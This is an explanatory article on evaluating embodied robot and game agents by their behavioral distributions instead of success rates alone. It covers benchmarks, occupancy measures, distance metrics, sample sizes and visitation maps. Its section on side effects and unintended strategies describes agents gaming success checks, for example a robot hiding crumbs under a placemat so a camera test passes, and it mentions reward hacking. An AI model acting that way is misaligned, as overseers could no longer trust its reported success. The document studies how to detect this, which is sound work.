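# Measuring behavioral distributions rather than success rates when evaluating embodied agents

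## What a success rate records and what it leaves out

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a body in a physical or simulated space, such as a warehouse robot or a computer-controlled character in a 3D game. Researchers usually judge such an agent by its success rate, the share of attempts in which it reaches a goal. Two agents with the same success rate can take different routes and treat the objects around them very differently. A growing number of methods therefore measure how often an agent shows each behavior, in both successful and failed attempts.

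### Policies, rollouts and success predicates

Evaluators test the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. The policy is usually a trained neural network. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera images, writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid L, h_t)$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ given a written instruction $L$ and the history $h_t$ of earlier actions and images. For a robot arm, one action is often a list of seven numbers, three that shift the gripper, three that rotate it, and one that opens or closes it.

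A rollout, or episode, is one run of the policy from start to end, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions. A success predicate is a yes-or-no test on the state of the world that classifies the rollout as a success or a failure.

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sets out conventions for evaluating tasks such as a wheeled robot finding the refrigerator in a house it has never visited. The robot must take a special "done" action to signal that it has finished, so a robot that drives past the refrigerator and keeps going fails. When the robot signals, evaluators measure its distance from the goal along the shortest route through the building, so that a robot on the wrong side of a wall does not count as close. The default limit is twice the robot's width, or 40 cm for a simulated robot 20 cm wide.

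Other evaluators use different distance limits for success. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 meters from the goal as the typical limit for robots that follow spoken or written directions. It also defines an "oracle" success rate, which counts a run as a success if the robot came within the limit at any point, even if it stopped farther away.

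The standard example for manipulation comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a suite of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one task, the arm must open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl in it. LIBERO defines goals as combinations of simple predicates, so this goal would combine Open(drawer) and In(bowl, drawer). The simulator ends the rollout as soon as every predicate is true. It does not check the arm's path or what happens to anything else on the counter.

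### Vision-language-action models and their test suites

Much of the recent evidence about robot behavior concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) describes how they are usually built. Engineers take a large network already trained on images and text, add a component that outputs actions, and train the combined network on recordings from many robots. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target tasks.

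LIBERO is one of the most widely used tests for these models, although Liu and colleagues built it to study how robots retain old skills while learning new ones. Three of its suites have ten tasks each. Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which object the arm must move, and Goal varies the instruction in a fixed scene. Another hundred tasks combine these variations, and ten of them, known as LIBERO-Long, require longer sequences of actions. Human operators recorded 50 demonstrations of every task.

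*RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) places the robot in whole kitchens, with 120 modeled scenes and 100 tasks. Of these tasks, 25 use a single skill, such as turning a knob, and 75 chain several skills into an activity, such as restocking a cabinet. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) expands the suite to 365 tasks and adds 2,500 kitchen scenes for training.

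The two suites currently produce very different scores. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models on LIBERO and found averages between 96.52% and 98.10%. On RoboCasa365, the best of four policies trained on 300 tasks at once averaged 20.0%, with 43.0% on single-skill tasks and 4.4% on multi-step tasks that were not in its training data. A success rate can still rank models on RoboCasa365, but it can barely do so on LIBERO.

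### How evaluators compute success

If $y_i$ is 1 when rollout $i$ satisfies the predicate and 0 when it does not, the success rate over $N$ rollouts is

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

Evaluators commonly run each task in LIBERO's four ten-task suites 50 times, for a total of 2,000 rollouts; *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) describes this protocol. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 1,967 successes out of 2,000, or 98.35%. Evaluations on physical robots use far fewer trials because the robot and its objects must be reset each time. *WISE* (2026) uses 20 trials per task and policy and counts partial completion as failure.

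A success rate also depends on when success is checked. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a rollout as successful if the condition holds at any timestep, while *LAPT-Scale* (2026) judges physical robots by the state of the task after execution. LIBERO's rule of stopping at the first success resembles the any-timestep rule, and *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) showed that it can count successes that don't last. *SPECOLA* reran 47 successful rollouts of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT on a LIBERO-Long task in which the arm places two mugs on two plates, but let the policy act for one more second after the success. The goal held throughout that second in only 16 of the 47. In one rollout, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the arm then lifted it off again.

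LIBERO also scored some successes as failures on the same task. It requires the center of each mug to lie within 30 mm of the center of its plate, measured horizontally. Another VLA, π0.5, failed five of its 50 rollouts, all by less than 4 mm, and in all five both mugs were resting on their plates. Counting those as successes would raise its score from 90% to 100%. Results from one task do not give an error rate for LIBERO as a whole, but 10 points is several times the gap between leading models on the benchmark.

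### Adding efficiency and partial credit

Navigation researchers have long used a measure that also rewards short routes. Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{d_i}{p_i}\right) .$$

Here $y_i$ is again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the route the agent took. A failure contributes 0 and a success contributes at most 1. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as it needs to. SPL alone doesn't distinguish these two agents, though the difference would matter to most people choosing a robot.

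SPL also depends on distance alone. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that turning in place does not lower an agent's score, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that pausing doesn't either and that the shortest path is often not the fastest. SPL is still used, for example in *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which applies it to 180 Minecraft tasks with reference routes from a shortest-path algorithm. Anderson and colleagues themselves suggested reporting other measures alongside it, including the number of contacts with obstacles and the full distribution of the path-length ratio.

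Manipulation researchers commonly refine the success rate by giving partial credit. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, gives the robot five instructions in a row and stops at the first failure, so each attempt scores between 0 and 5. One baseline in *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* completed 4.335 instructions on average and finished all five in 71.6% of sequences. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting the share of completed sub-tasks alongside the share of completed tasks.

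Partial credit shows the step at which a failed rollout broke down, but it doesn't distinguish between successful rollouts. Every rollout that completes all the steps gets full marks, regardless of how it completed them.

Terminal success, the result of the predicate when the rollout ends, is still the headline figure in new benchmarks. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 general-purpose AI models that controlled simulated robot arms through written commands. Human annotators labeled nine aspects of the models' behavior, such as whether they noticed and corrected their own errors, but terminal success "remains the primary outcome" in the paper. In a task that required putting five objects in a basket, the strongest model placed 61 of 100 objects over 20 episodes but completed none of the episodes, so its terminal success rate was zero.

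*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise ranks agents by success rate, on 35 simulated science experiments. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had a success rate of 41.4%. The paper's survey of earlier benchmarks lists RoboCasa among those that score only the final state.

### The case against success as the sole criterion

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument against relying on the success rate alone. They objected that robotics papers often gave a percentage without the number of runs, the starting conditions or even a definition of success. They had run into the last problem themselves when three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then knock over the cup while putting it down. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

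In one evaluation, a two-armed robot had to place an energy bar on a tray. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and policy B in 14, a difference too small to show that either is better. But the two behaved differently. In six of its seven failures, A missed the bar or dropped it too early. B picked up the bar in all 20 attempts, and each of its six failures came afterwards, when it moved away from the tray or put the bar down somewhere else. B also moved more smoothly when it succeeded. Collisions with other items did not count as failures.

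Another of their tasks, pushing a bowl across a table, shows how much successes can vary within a single policy. In one successful rollout, the robot made contact almost at once and finished in 4 seconds. In another, it swung back and forth above the bowl before touching it and took 15 seconds.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommended supplementing the success rate with a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task, measures of smoothness, and rules in a formal language called Signal Temporal Logic. Such a rule might require the gripper to be near the table whenever it closes. Software can then calculate whether a trajectory obeyed the rule and by what margin. The examples come from small trials on a few tasks, so they show that behavior can differ even when scores are equal, but not how common this is.

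### Side effects and unintended strategies

Of the behaviors a success rate conceals, two kinds matter most for safety. The first is a side effect, which is a change to the world that the task did not call for. Suppose a kitchen robot has to put a mug in the sink, and its success predicate is In(mug, sink). The robot reaches across the counter, sweeps a glass onto the floor, and lowers the mug into the sink. The predicate is true, so the rollout counts as a success.

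An unintended strategy is a way of scoring well that the designers did not have in mind. Suppose a robot has to clear crumbs off a table, and a rollout counts as a success if an overhead camera image shows no crumbs. If the robot slides a placemat over the crumbs, nothing breaks or spills and the rollout counts as a success, but the crumbs are still on the table.

LIBERO has a milder version of the second problem. *LangForce* (2026) tested a policy that received camera images but no instructions. The policy still succeeded in 99.6% of rollouts on the Object suite and 90.2% on the Spatial suite, but only 9.8% on the Goal suite, where one scene goes with ten different instructions. A high score on the Object suite is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions, because the scene alone identifies the task.

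An obvious response is to write a stricter predicate. In EmbodiedLab, Gao and colleagues count a run as a success only if the agent also restores every part of the laboratory bench that the goal does not involve. This would catch the displaced glass, but not a violent collision that left everything standing. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found excessive contact forces in successful LIBERO rollouts. Designers can add a clause for each hazard they foresee, but unintended strategies are by definition unforeseen, which is a reason to look at what the agent did before deciding what to test for.

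### Behavior as a distribution

A policy rarely produces the same trajectory twice. Objects start in different places, and many policies choose their actions partly at random. The behavioral distribution of a policy is the set of probabilities with which it produces different states, actions or trajectories. In the simplest case, where the policy observes the full state $s_t$ of the world, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

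$$p_\pi(\tau) = \mu_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\mu_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and $P$ describes how the world responds to an action. The success rate is an estimate of one quantity from this distribution: the total probability of all the trajectories that satisfy the predicate.

Two of the three terms in the formula describe the setting rather than the policy, so a measured distribution holds for a particular robot in a particular room. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from one group of starting positions. After someone reorganized the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts from the same positions.

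Evaluators can measure the distribution at several levels. The simplest is position, or how often the robot's base or gripper was in each part of the space. Theorists use a more general version, the occupancy measure, which gives the frequency of every state or state-action pair. A second level is the robot's actions. In the energy-bar trials, for instance, policy B tended to close its gripper lower than policy A.

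Whole trajectories show things that positions and single actions can't, such as the order of events or the choice between two routes. For example, the energy-bar robot could use either arm. A policy that always used the left arm could place as many bars on the tray as one that alternated, and only comparing complete rollouts would reliably distinguish them.

The remaining level covers changes to objects, including those the instruction never mentioned. A simulator holds the position of every object at every step, so recording what moved takes little more than saving those positions. In a physical kitchen, someone has to install sensors or watch.

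## What equal scores can hide, in theory

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Its mathematics shows precisely how differently two policies can behave while earning the same score.

### Occupancy measures

For a state $s$ and an action $a$, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the occupancy measure, the share of its time that a policy spends on that pair, as

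$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\right].$$

The last term is 1 if the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later steps less weight. The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the values so that they add up to 1.

Adding the values for all the actions in a state gives the state-only occupancy measure, $\rho_\pi(s)=\sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a)$. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) relates the two measures by $\rho_\pi(s,a)=\rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, which is the time spent in a state multiplied by the probability of taking the action there.

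Robot rollouts end, so evaluators can also count visits without discounting. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) uses expected visit counts of this kind. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) gives each step of a $T$-step episode a weight of $1/T$. If episodes differ in length, evaluators have to choose how to combine them. Pooling all the steps gives a 500-step episode ten times the weight of a 50-step one, while averaging each episode's distribution weights the episodes equally.

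### One score, many distributions

A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a policy's return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects. After the same scaling by $1-\gamma$, the expected return is

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

This is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward, which is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. A success rate has the same form, because it equals the expected total reward per episode when the step that completes the task earns 1, every other step earns 0 and there is no discounting.

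For a fixed reward function, the statement "this policy scores 0.9" is therefore a single linear equation, and the occupancy measure has one unknown for every state-action pair. The unknowns also have to obey the flow constraints,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),$$

which require the time spent in a state to match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere. The occupancy measures that satisfy them form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

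In a small world with 100 states and four actions, an occupancy measure has 400 entries. The flow constraints remove 100 degrees of freedom and fixing the score removes one more, leaving as many as 299. The highest attainable score is an exception, because there may be only one occupancy measure that achieves it. But when the success predicate ignores the route, there are usually many ways to reach 100%.

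### From occupancy back to policy

A complete occupancy measure contains far more than a score does. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that every solution of the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, one that chooses its action from the current state alone by a rule that never changes. Division recovers the policy:

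$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

If a robot spends 4% of all its steps in a doorway and 3% of all its steps turning left in that doorway, it turns left on 75% of its steps there.

The division is undefined (zero over zero) for states the policy never visits. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, call this unimportant because the agent will almost surely never reach those states. That holds only while the environment stays the same. For example, two robots with identical occupancy measures in an empty kitchen could act very differently when a child walks in.

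Position data alone lose more, including direction and speed. A robot that circles a table clockwise and one that circles it counterclockwise can spend the same share of time at every point. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with speed, in which an expert completes 100 fast cycles of a movement while its imitator completes 10 slow ones. Their state distributions roughly match, but would not if the state included velocity. Evaluators who care how hard a robot might hit something therefore need to record its velocity as well as its position.

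Even the full state-action occupancy measure loses information when policies have memory, as many robot policies do. Laroche and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure and expected return. Their theorem covers both discounted and undiscounted problems. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits a 1988 proof by Borkar for the discounted case.

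The two policies can still produce different trajectories. Laroche and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, one that leaves the state unchanged and one that ends the episode. Suppose the repeatable action is wiping a table. One robot counts its wipes and always stops after four. A second robot has no memory and wipes with probability 4/5 at each step, so it also averages four wipes and one stop per episode. The undiscounted occupancy measures are therefore identical. But the second robot stops without wiping in 20% of episodes and wipes ten times or more in 11%. If the table needs three wipes, the first robot always cleans it and the second does so in 51% of episodes. The occupancy measures would differ if the recorded state included how dirty the table is.

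Equal branch frequencies can also hide differences in routes. Imagine two junctions in a row, each with a left and a right branch. One robot flips a coin at the start and keeps to that side, while another flips a new coin at each junction. Both robots take each branch half the time, but only the second ever switches sides, which it does in half of its rollouts.

Laroche and colleagues exclude policies that carry memory from one episode to the next, because their occupancy measure changes between episodes. Likewise, a robot that keeps learning after deployment has no single behavioral distribution to estimate.

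### Two corridors and a vase

In a small example, two corridors, A and B, each three cells long, connect a start cell to a goal cell. A vase stands in the middle of corridor B and breaks whenever the robot passes. Policy P always takes corridor A. Policy Q takes A in half of its episodes and B in the other half. Both policies reach the goal every time and visit five cells, so they have the same success rate and SPL, even though Q has the side effect of breaking the vase in half of its episodes.

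The undiscounted share of visits to each cell is:

| Cell | Policy P | Policy Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Each cell of corridor A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Each cell of corridor B | 0 | 0.10 |
| Goal | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The simplest distance between two distributions is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Six cells differ by 0.10 each, so the total variation here is 0.30. Q breaks the vase in 50% of its episodes and P never does.

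The 0.30 is lower than 50% because it compares shares of time, and both policies spend two of their five steps in the same cells. If they also walked down a shared hallway, so that each episode had 47 shared cells and three corridor cells, the total variation would fall to 0.03, even though Q would break just as many vases. Comparing complete trajectories avoids this dilution. P always produces the corridor-A trajectory and Q produces it half the time, so the total variation between trajectories is 0.50 however long the hallway is.

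A distance also doesn't show which policy does more damage. If the vase were in corridor A instead, P would break it in every episode and Q in half of them, but the distance between their visit shares would still be 0.30.

### Five distances and how each can mislead

In the table below, $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions and $m$ is their average, $(p+q)/2$. Most of the definitions follow *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002), but Hellinger distance is rescaled here so that its maximum is 1.

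| Distance | Formula | Range | P and Q in the corridors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | $\frac12\sum_x \lvert p(x)-q(x)\rvert$ | 0 to 1 | 0.30 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\frac12\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}+\frac12\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$ | 0 to 1 bit | 0.187 bits |
| Hellinger | $\sqrt{1-\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}}$ | 0 to 1 | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared, with $q$ as reference | $\sum_x \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{q(x)}$ | 0 to infinity | 0.6 if Q is the reference, infinite if P is |
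| Wasserstein (earth mover's) | smallest average distance that turns $p$ into $q$ | 0 to the width of the space | 0.3 times the gap between the corridors |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret, since it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. It doesn't depend on how the differences are spread out. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions over ten outcomes with a uniform one. If the outcomes are rooms, one robot spends 60% of its time in a single room and 10% in each of four others, and another spends 20% in each of five. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from a robot that divides its time evenly among all ten rooms, though the first robot's time is much more concentrated.

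Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each of two distributions is from their average, then takes the mean of the two results. In the corridors, these are 0.249 and 0.125 bits, which gives a divergence of 0.187 bits. This value can't be read directly as a probability, and it depends on the base of the logarithm. With the natural logarithm, the same result is 0.129. In bits, the divergence never exceeds total variation, as *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (2022) notes, so comparing the two is a useful check on a calculation.

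Jensen-Shannon divergence also reaches its maximum as soon as two distributions stop overlapping. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) works through an example from *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) with two distributions spread along parallel lines. Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same maximum value for any gap between the lines, while Wasserstein distance equals the gap. Total variation and Hellinger distance also reach their maximum when distributions don't overlap, so all three measures give the same value for a robot that stays 10 cm to the left of its reference path and one in the wrong building.

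Hellinger distance is more sensitive to rare behavior than total variation is. If two policies are identical except that one does something 1% of the time that the other never does, the total variation is 0.01 and the Hellinger distance is 0.07. Reading 0.07 as a difference in frequency would overstate it sevenfold. The squared Hellinger distance is useful for planning experiments because it governs how many samples are needed to distinguish two distributions, as *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) explains. Here the square is 0.005, which suggests hundreds of rollouts.

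Chi-squared distance divides by the reference probability, so it grows quickly when an agent goes where the reference rarely does. That is a reason to use it to flag unusual behavior, and Laidlaw and colleagues penalize it during training to limit reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward. But with P as the reference, the distance would be infinite even if Q entered corridor B only once in a million episodes. Evaluators who estimate the reference from a limited set of recordings face the same problem, because any state missing from the recordings gets zero probability.

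Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In the corridor example, 30% of the probability moves from A to B. The Wasserstein distance is 3 meters if the corridors are 10 meters apart and 6 cm if they are 20 cm apart, even though the vase breaks equally often in both cases. A robot that spends 1% of its time 100 meters off course and a robot that is always 1 meter off course are both at a distance of 1 meter from a robot that stays on course.

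It also needs a rule for measuring how far apart two states are. That is simple for positions but not for a mixture of joint angles, speeds and gripper states. Dadashi and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation in the expert's data. Under that rule, a dimension in which the expert hardly varies strongly influences the result, whether or not it matters for safety.

### What a small distance guarantees

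Total variation has a useful connection to reward. Suppose $R$ lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, and let $c$ be the midpoint. Both occupancy measures add up to 1, so subtracting $c$ from every reward lowers both returns equally. The difference in return between policies 1 and 2 is then

$$\left|J_1-J_2\right|=\left|\sum_{s,a}(\rho_1-\rho_2)(R-c)\right|\le\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{2}\sum_{s,a}\left|\rho_1-\rho_2\right|=(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho_1,\rho_2).$$

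The inequality holds because $|R-c|$ is at most half the range of the reward. It covers every reward function within that range, including penalties nobody has thought of yet. No tighter bound is possible in general, because in the corridors, a penalty of 1 for each step in corridor B makes the returns of P and Q differ by exactly 0.30.

The bound has two limits when used for safety. It applies to an average over steps, so small differences can add up over a long episode. With a total variation of 0.01 and episodes of 1,000 steps, one policy could have ten more collisions per episode than the other. The bound also covers only penalties that can be computed from what the evaluator recorded. If two policies have identical position data, it guarantees equal average penalties on position but not on speed, because one policy may be moving twice as fast.

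Equal reward, however, puts no useful limit on the distance between two policies' behavior distributions. A policy that always takes corridor A and one that always takes corridor B have the same success rate, but the total variation distance between them is 0.60 over cells and 1, the maximum, over trajectories. Two policies have equal return whenever the differences in how often they visit each state, weighted by reward, sum to zero. Shifting visits between states with the same reward therefore leaves the return unchanged, however large the shift.

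Dadashi and colleagues found an example of this in practice. They trained simulated bodies to imitate an expert, using their own method, PWIL, and an earlier one, DAC. On a two-legged walker, the two methods earned similar returns, but PWIL's state-action distribution was closer to the expert's by Wasserstein distance. PWIL was expected to be closer because it trains agents to reduce that distance.

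More measurements narrow the possibilities. Syed and colleagues point out that if each state-action pair has its own reward function, which equals 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the returns together are the occupancy measure. Policies that tie on all of these returns therefore have identical occupancy. With a smaller set of measurements, each measure of time spent in an unwanted state adds one equation that the occupancy must satisfy. Ten such measures would reduce the 299 remaining dimensions of the 100-state world only to 289, so their value depends on choosing the ten that matter.

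### How many rollouts it takes

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator knows the true probabilities. In practice, the evaluator estimates them from rollouts, often 50 per task, the usual number on LIBERO. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites one laboratory's standard of 50 rollouts per task and condition on physical robots and 200 in simulation.

A behavior that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a probability of $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, of not appearing in 50 rollouts. It takes 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If no vase breaks in 50 rollouts, the 95% upper limit on the true breakage rate is 5.8%. If none breaks in ten, the limit is 26%. *HandsOn* (2026), a benchmark that uses ten trials per task, warns that zero successes out of ten does not imply a true success rate of zero, and the same applies to accidents.

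A success rate is much easier to estimate than the frequency of a rare behavior. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the 95% margin of error for a success rate near 50% at about 30 percentage points with 10 trials and 10 percentage points with 100. So 100 rollouts give a usable success rate, but on average they contain only one instance of a behavior that occurs in 1% of rollouts.

These calculations treat rollouts as independent, which *Memory Without Curation* (2026) assumes explicitly, but steps within a rollout are not independent. Fifty rollouts of policy Q contain 150 steps in the corridors but only 50 choices of corridor, because the first step into a corridor determines the next two. Treating the 150 steps as independent would give a standard error of 4 points for Q's preference between corridors, instead of the correct 7. With corridors 200 steps long, the standard error would be too small by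 a factor of 14. Evaluators can avoid this by resampling whole rollouts, rather than steps, when they compute margins of error.

Rollouts can also share a source of variation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that the relevant sample size for claims about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects. If a robot handles five new cups 20 times each, the evaluation has 100 rollouts but only five samples of how the robot handles new cups.

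Measuring a detailed distribution takes far more data than measuring a success rate. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, shows that with $n$ independent samples and $k$ bins, the expected total variation distance between the measured distribution and the true one is at most $\frac12\sqrt{k/n}$. To guarantee an expected error of at most 0.05 with this bound, an evaluator needs 200 samples for two bins, such as success and failure, 10,000 for a 10-by-10 grid of floor cells, and a million for a 100-by-100 grid. A policy that keeps to a few cells requires fewer samples, but the number still rises with the number of cells it uses.

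With too few samples, the measured distance between two policies is mostly noise. Suppose an evaluator draws a batch of 50 independent positions from a policy that visits 100 cells equally often, then draws a second batch of 50 from the same policy. The expected total variation distance between the two batches is about 0.67, though the true distance is zero. A measured distance between two policies therefore means little until the evaluator compares it with the distance between two batches from one policy.

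Coarser questions take fewer rollouts to answer. An evaluator who records one number per rollout, such as peak contact force, can estimate the whole cumulative curve (the share of rollouts below each level) without bins. An inequality that Canonne reviews shows that 185 independent rollouts are enough to place the entire curve within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. Graded measurements can also distinguish two policies in fewer trials than pass-or-fail results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison that needed 80 trials with binary outcomes and 18 with a continuous score.

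## Maps of where agents go

A visitation map, or heatmap, shows how often an agent was in each part of a space. It displays the position part of the occupancy measure, so it can reveal a difference between two policies that earn the same score. People looking at a map can also easily see plans and skills that the underlying counts don't support.

### How to make a visitation map

The evaluator starts by logging the agent's position at every time step. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, did this for agents in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter game Doom.

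Next, the evaluator divides the floor into bins, usually square cells, and counts the logged steps in each one. If $n_c$ is the count for cell $c$, the agent's share of time there is

$$\hat p(c)=\frac{n_c}{\sum_{c'} n_{c'}}.$$

This division lets readers compare a map of 50 episodes with a map of 500. Dividing by the busiest cell's count instead would give every map the same peak brightness, whether the agent spent 2% or 40% of its time in that cell.

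Huang used circles instead of cells. Each logged position gets a circle with a radius of 10 map units, which is brightest at the center and fades to nothing at the edge. The resulting map is smoother, but a circle can extend through a wall, so an agent that stays close to one side may appear to have been on the other side too.

A map's color scale determines whether rare behavior is visible. Suppose a map covers 1,000 episodes, and the busiest cell has 21,000 steps. In ten of the episodes, the agent spends 20 steps in a corner where it shouldn't be, so that corner has 200 steps. On a linear scale, the corner has less than 1% of the maximum brightness and looks black. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase changes the color by the same amount, its color is about halfway between that of a cell with a single step and that of the busiest cell.

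It is usually worth making separate maps for different stages of training, because the policy changes and a map that combines data from the whole run doesn't describe the policy at any one stage.

Separate maps for successes and failures are useful because failed episodes often run until the time limit. If 90 successful episodes take 50 steps each and ten failures take 500 each, the failures account for 53% of the steps on a pooled map. The map would then mostly show where the agent goes when it fails, even though it succeeds 90% of the time.

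To compare two policies, an evaluator can subtract one normalized map from the other and show positive and negative differences in different colors. In the earlier vase example, subtracting policy Q's map from policy P's gives +0.10 in each cell of corridor A and −0.10 in each cell of corridor B. The second map can also come from people, as in an occupancy study of the shooter game Counter-Strike. Some of any difference will be sampling noise, which the evaluator can gauge by subtracting two maps of the same policy.

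### HASARD: maps beside rewards and costs

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six Doom tasks that reward an agent for progress and assign a separate cost to unsafe behavior. In Precipice Plunge, the agent earns reward by descending a cave, and the cost is the health it loses in falls. In Volcanic Venture, it collects items, and the cost is the health it loses by standing on lava.

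They compared several training methods, including PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that here ignores the cost. Another, PPOPID, keeps adjusting the balance between reward and cost during training to hold the average cost within a budget. Each map pools the agent's 1,000 most recent episodes and lays them over the floor plan. These are the results for the easiest level of the two tasks:

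| Task | Method | Reward | Cost | Tomilin and colleagues' reading of the map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precipice Plunge | PPO | 243.42 | 475.62 | Leaps straight to the bottom |
| Precipice Plunge | PPOPID | 231.53 | 43.91 | Follows the winding path down |
| Volcanic Venture | PPO | 51.64 | 172.93 | Circles for items and neglects lava |
| Volcanic Venture | PPOPID | 45.23 | 50.53 | Crosses the central area to avoid lava |

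In the cave, PPOPID earned 95% of PPO's reward at 9% of its cost. The rewards alone would give little reason to suspect that one agent was jumping off a cliff. The scores come from agents trained for 500 million steps and the maps from agents trained for 100 million, so the two don't describe exactly the same policies.

The published scoring rules provide a check on the reading of the cave map. The agent earns 0.05 for each unit it descends, so PPO's reward corresponds to a descent of about 4,868 units. Each fall adds 0.1 health points to the cost for every unit beyond the first 96. A single fall of 4,868 units would therefore add about 477, and two harmful falls covering the same distance would add about 468. PPO's average cost was 475.62, so it must have made nearly the whole descent in a single fall in most episodes. PPOPID's cost corresponds to about 439 units of falling beyond the 96-unit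 limit, so it still sometimes fell too far.

The reading of the lava map is harder to support. HASARD places the lava tiles at random, so a map that pools 1,000 episodes can't show whether the agent was standing on lava. The cost measures this more directly, because the agent loses one health point for every time step on lava. At that rate, the PPO agent spent about 173 of its 2,100 steps on lava, or 8%, and the PPOPID agent about 2%. Lava covers 60% of the floor on this level, so an agent that neglected it would presumably have stood on it far more than 8% of the time. The fully trained PPO agent therefore seems to have stayed off most of the lava or jumped over it.

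The maps can also track how an agent's behavior changes during training. In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and has to avoid poison, Tomilin and colleagues mapped PPOPID at five points. The agent first wandered at random and bumped into walls, then roamed widely at a high cost. Its cost then fell, and it later learned to collect many items safely. The map suggests that the cost was low in the middle of training because the agent hardly moved, so the cost alone would have given a misleading picture of its progress on safety.

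### How game studios find exploits

An exploit is an unintended strategy that gives a player an unfair advantage. Game studios want to find exploits before players do, and one way to look for them is to map where test agents go.

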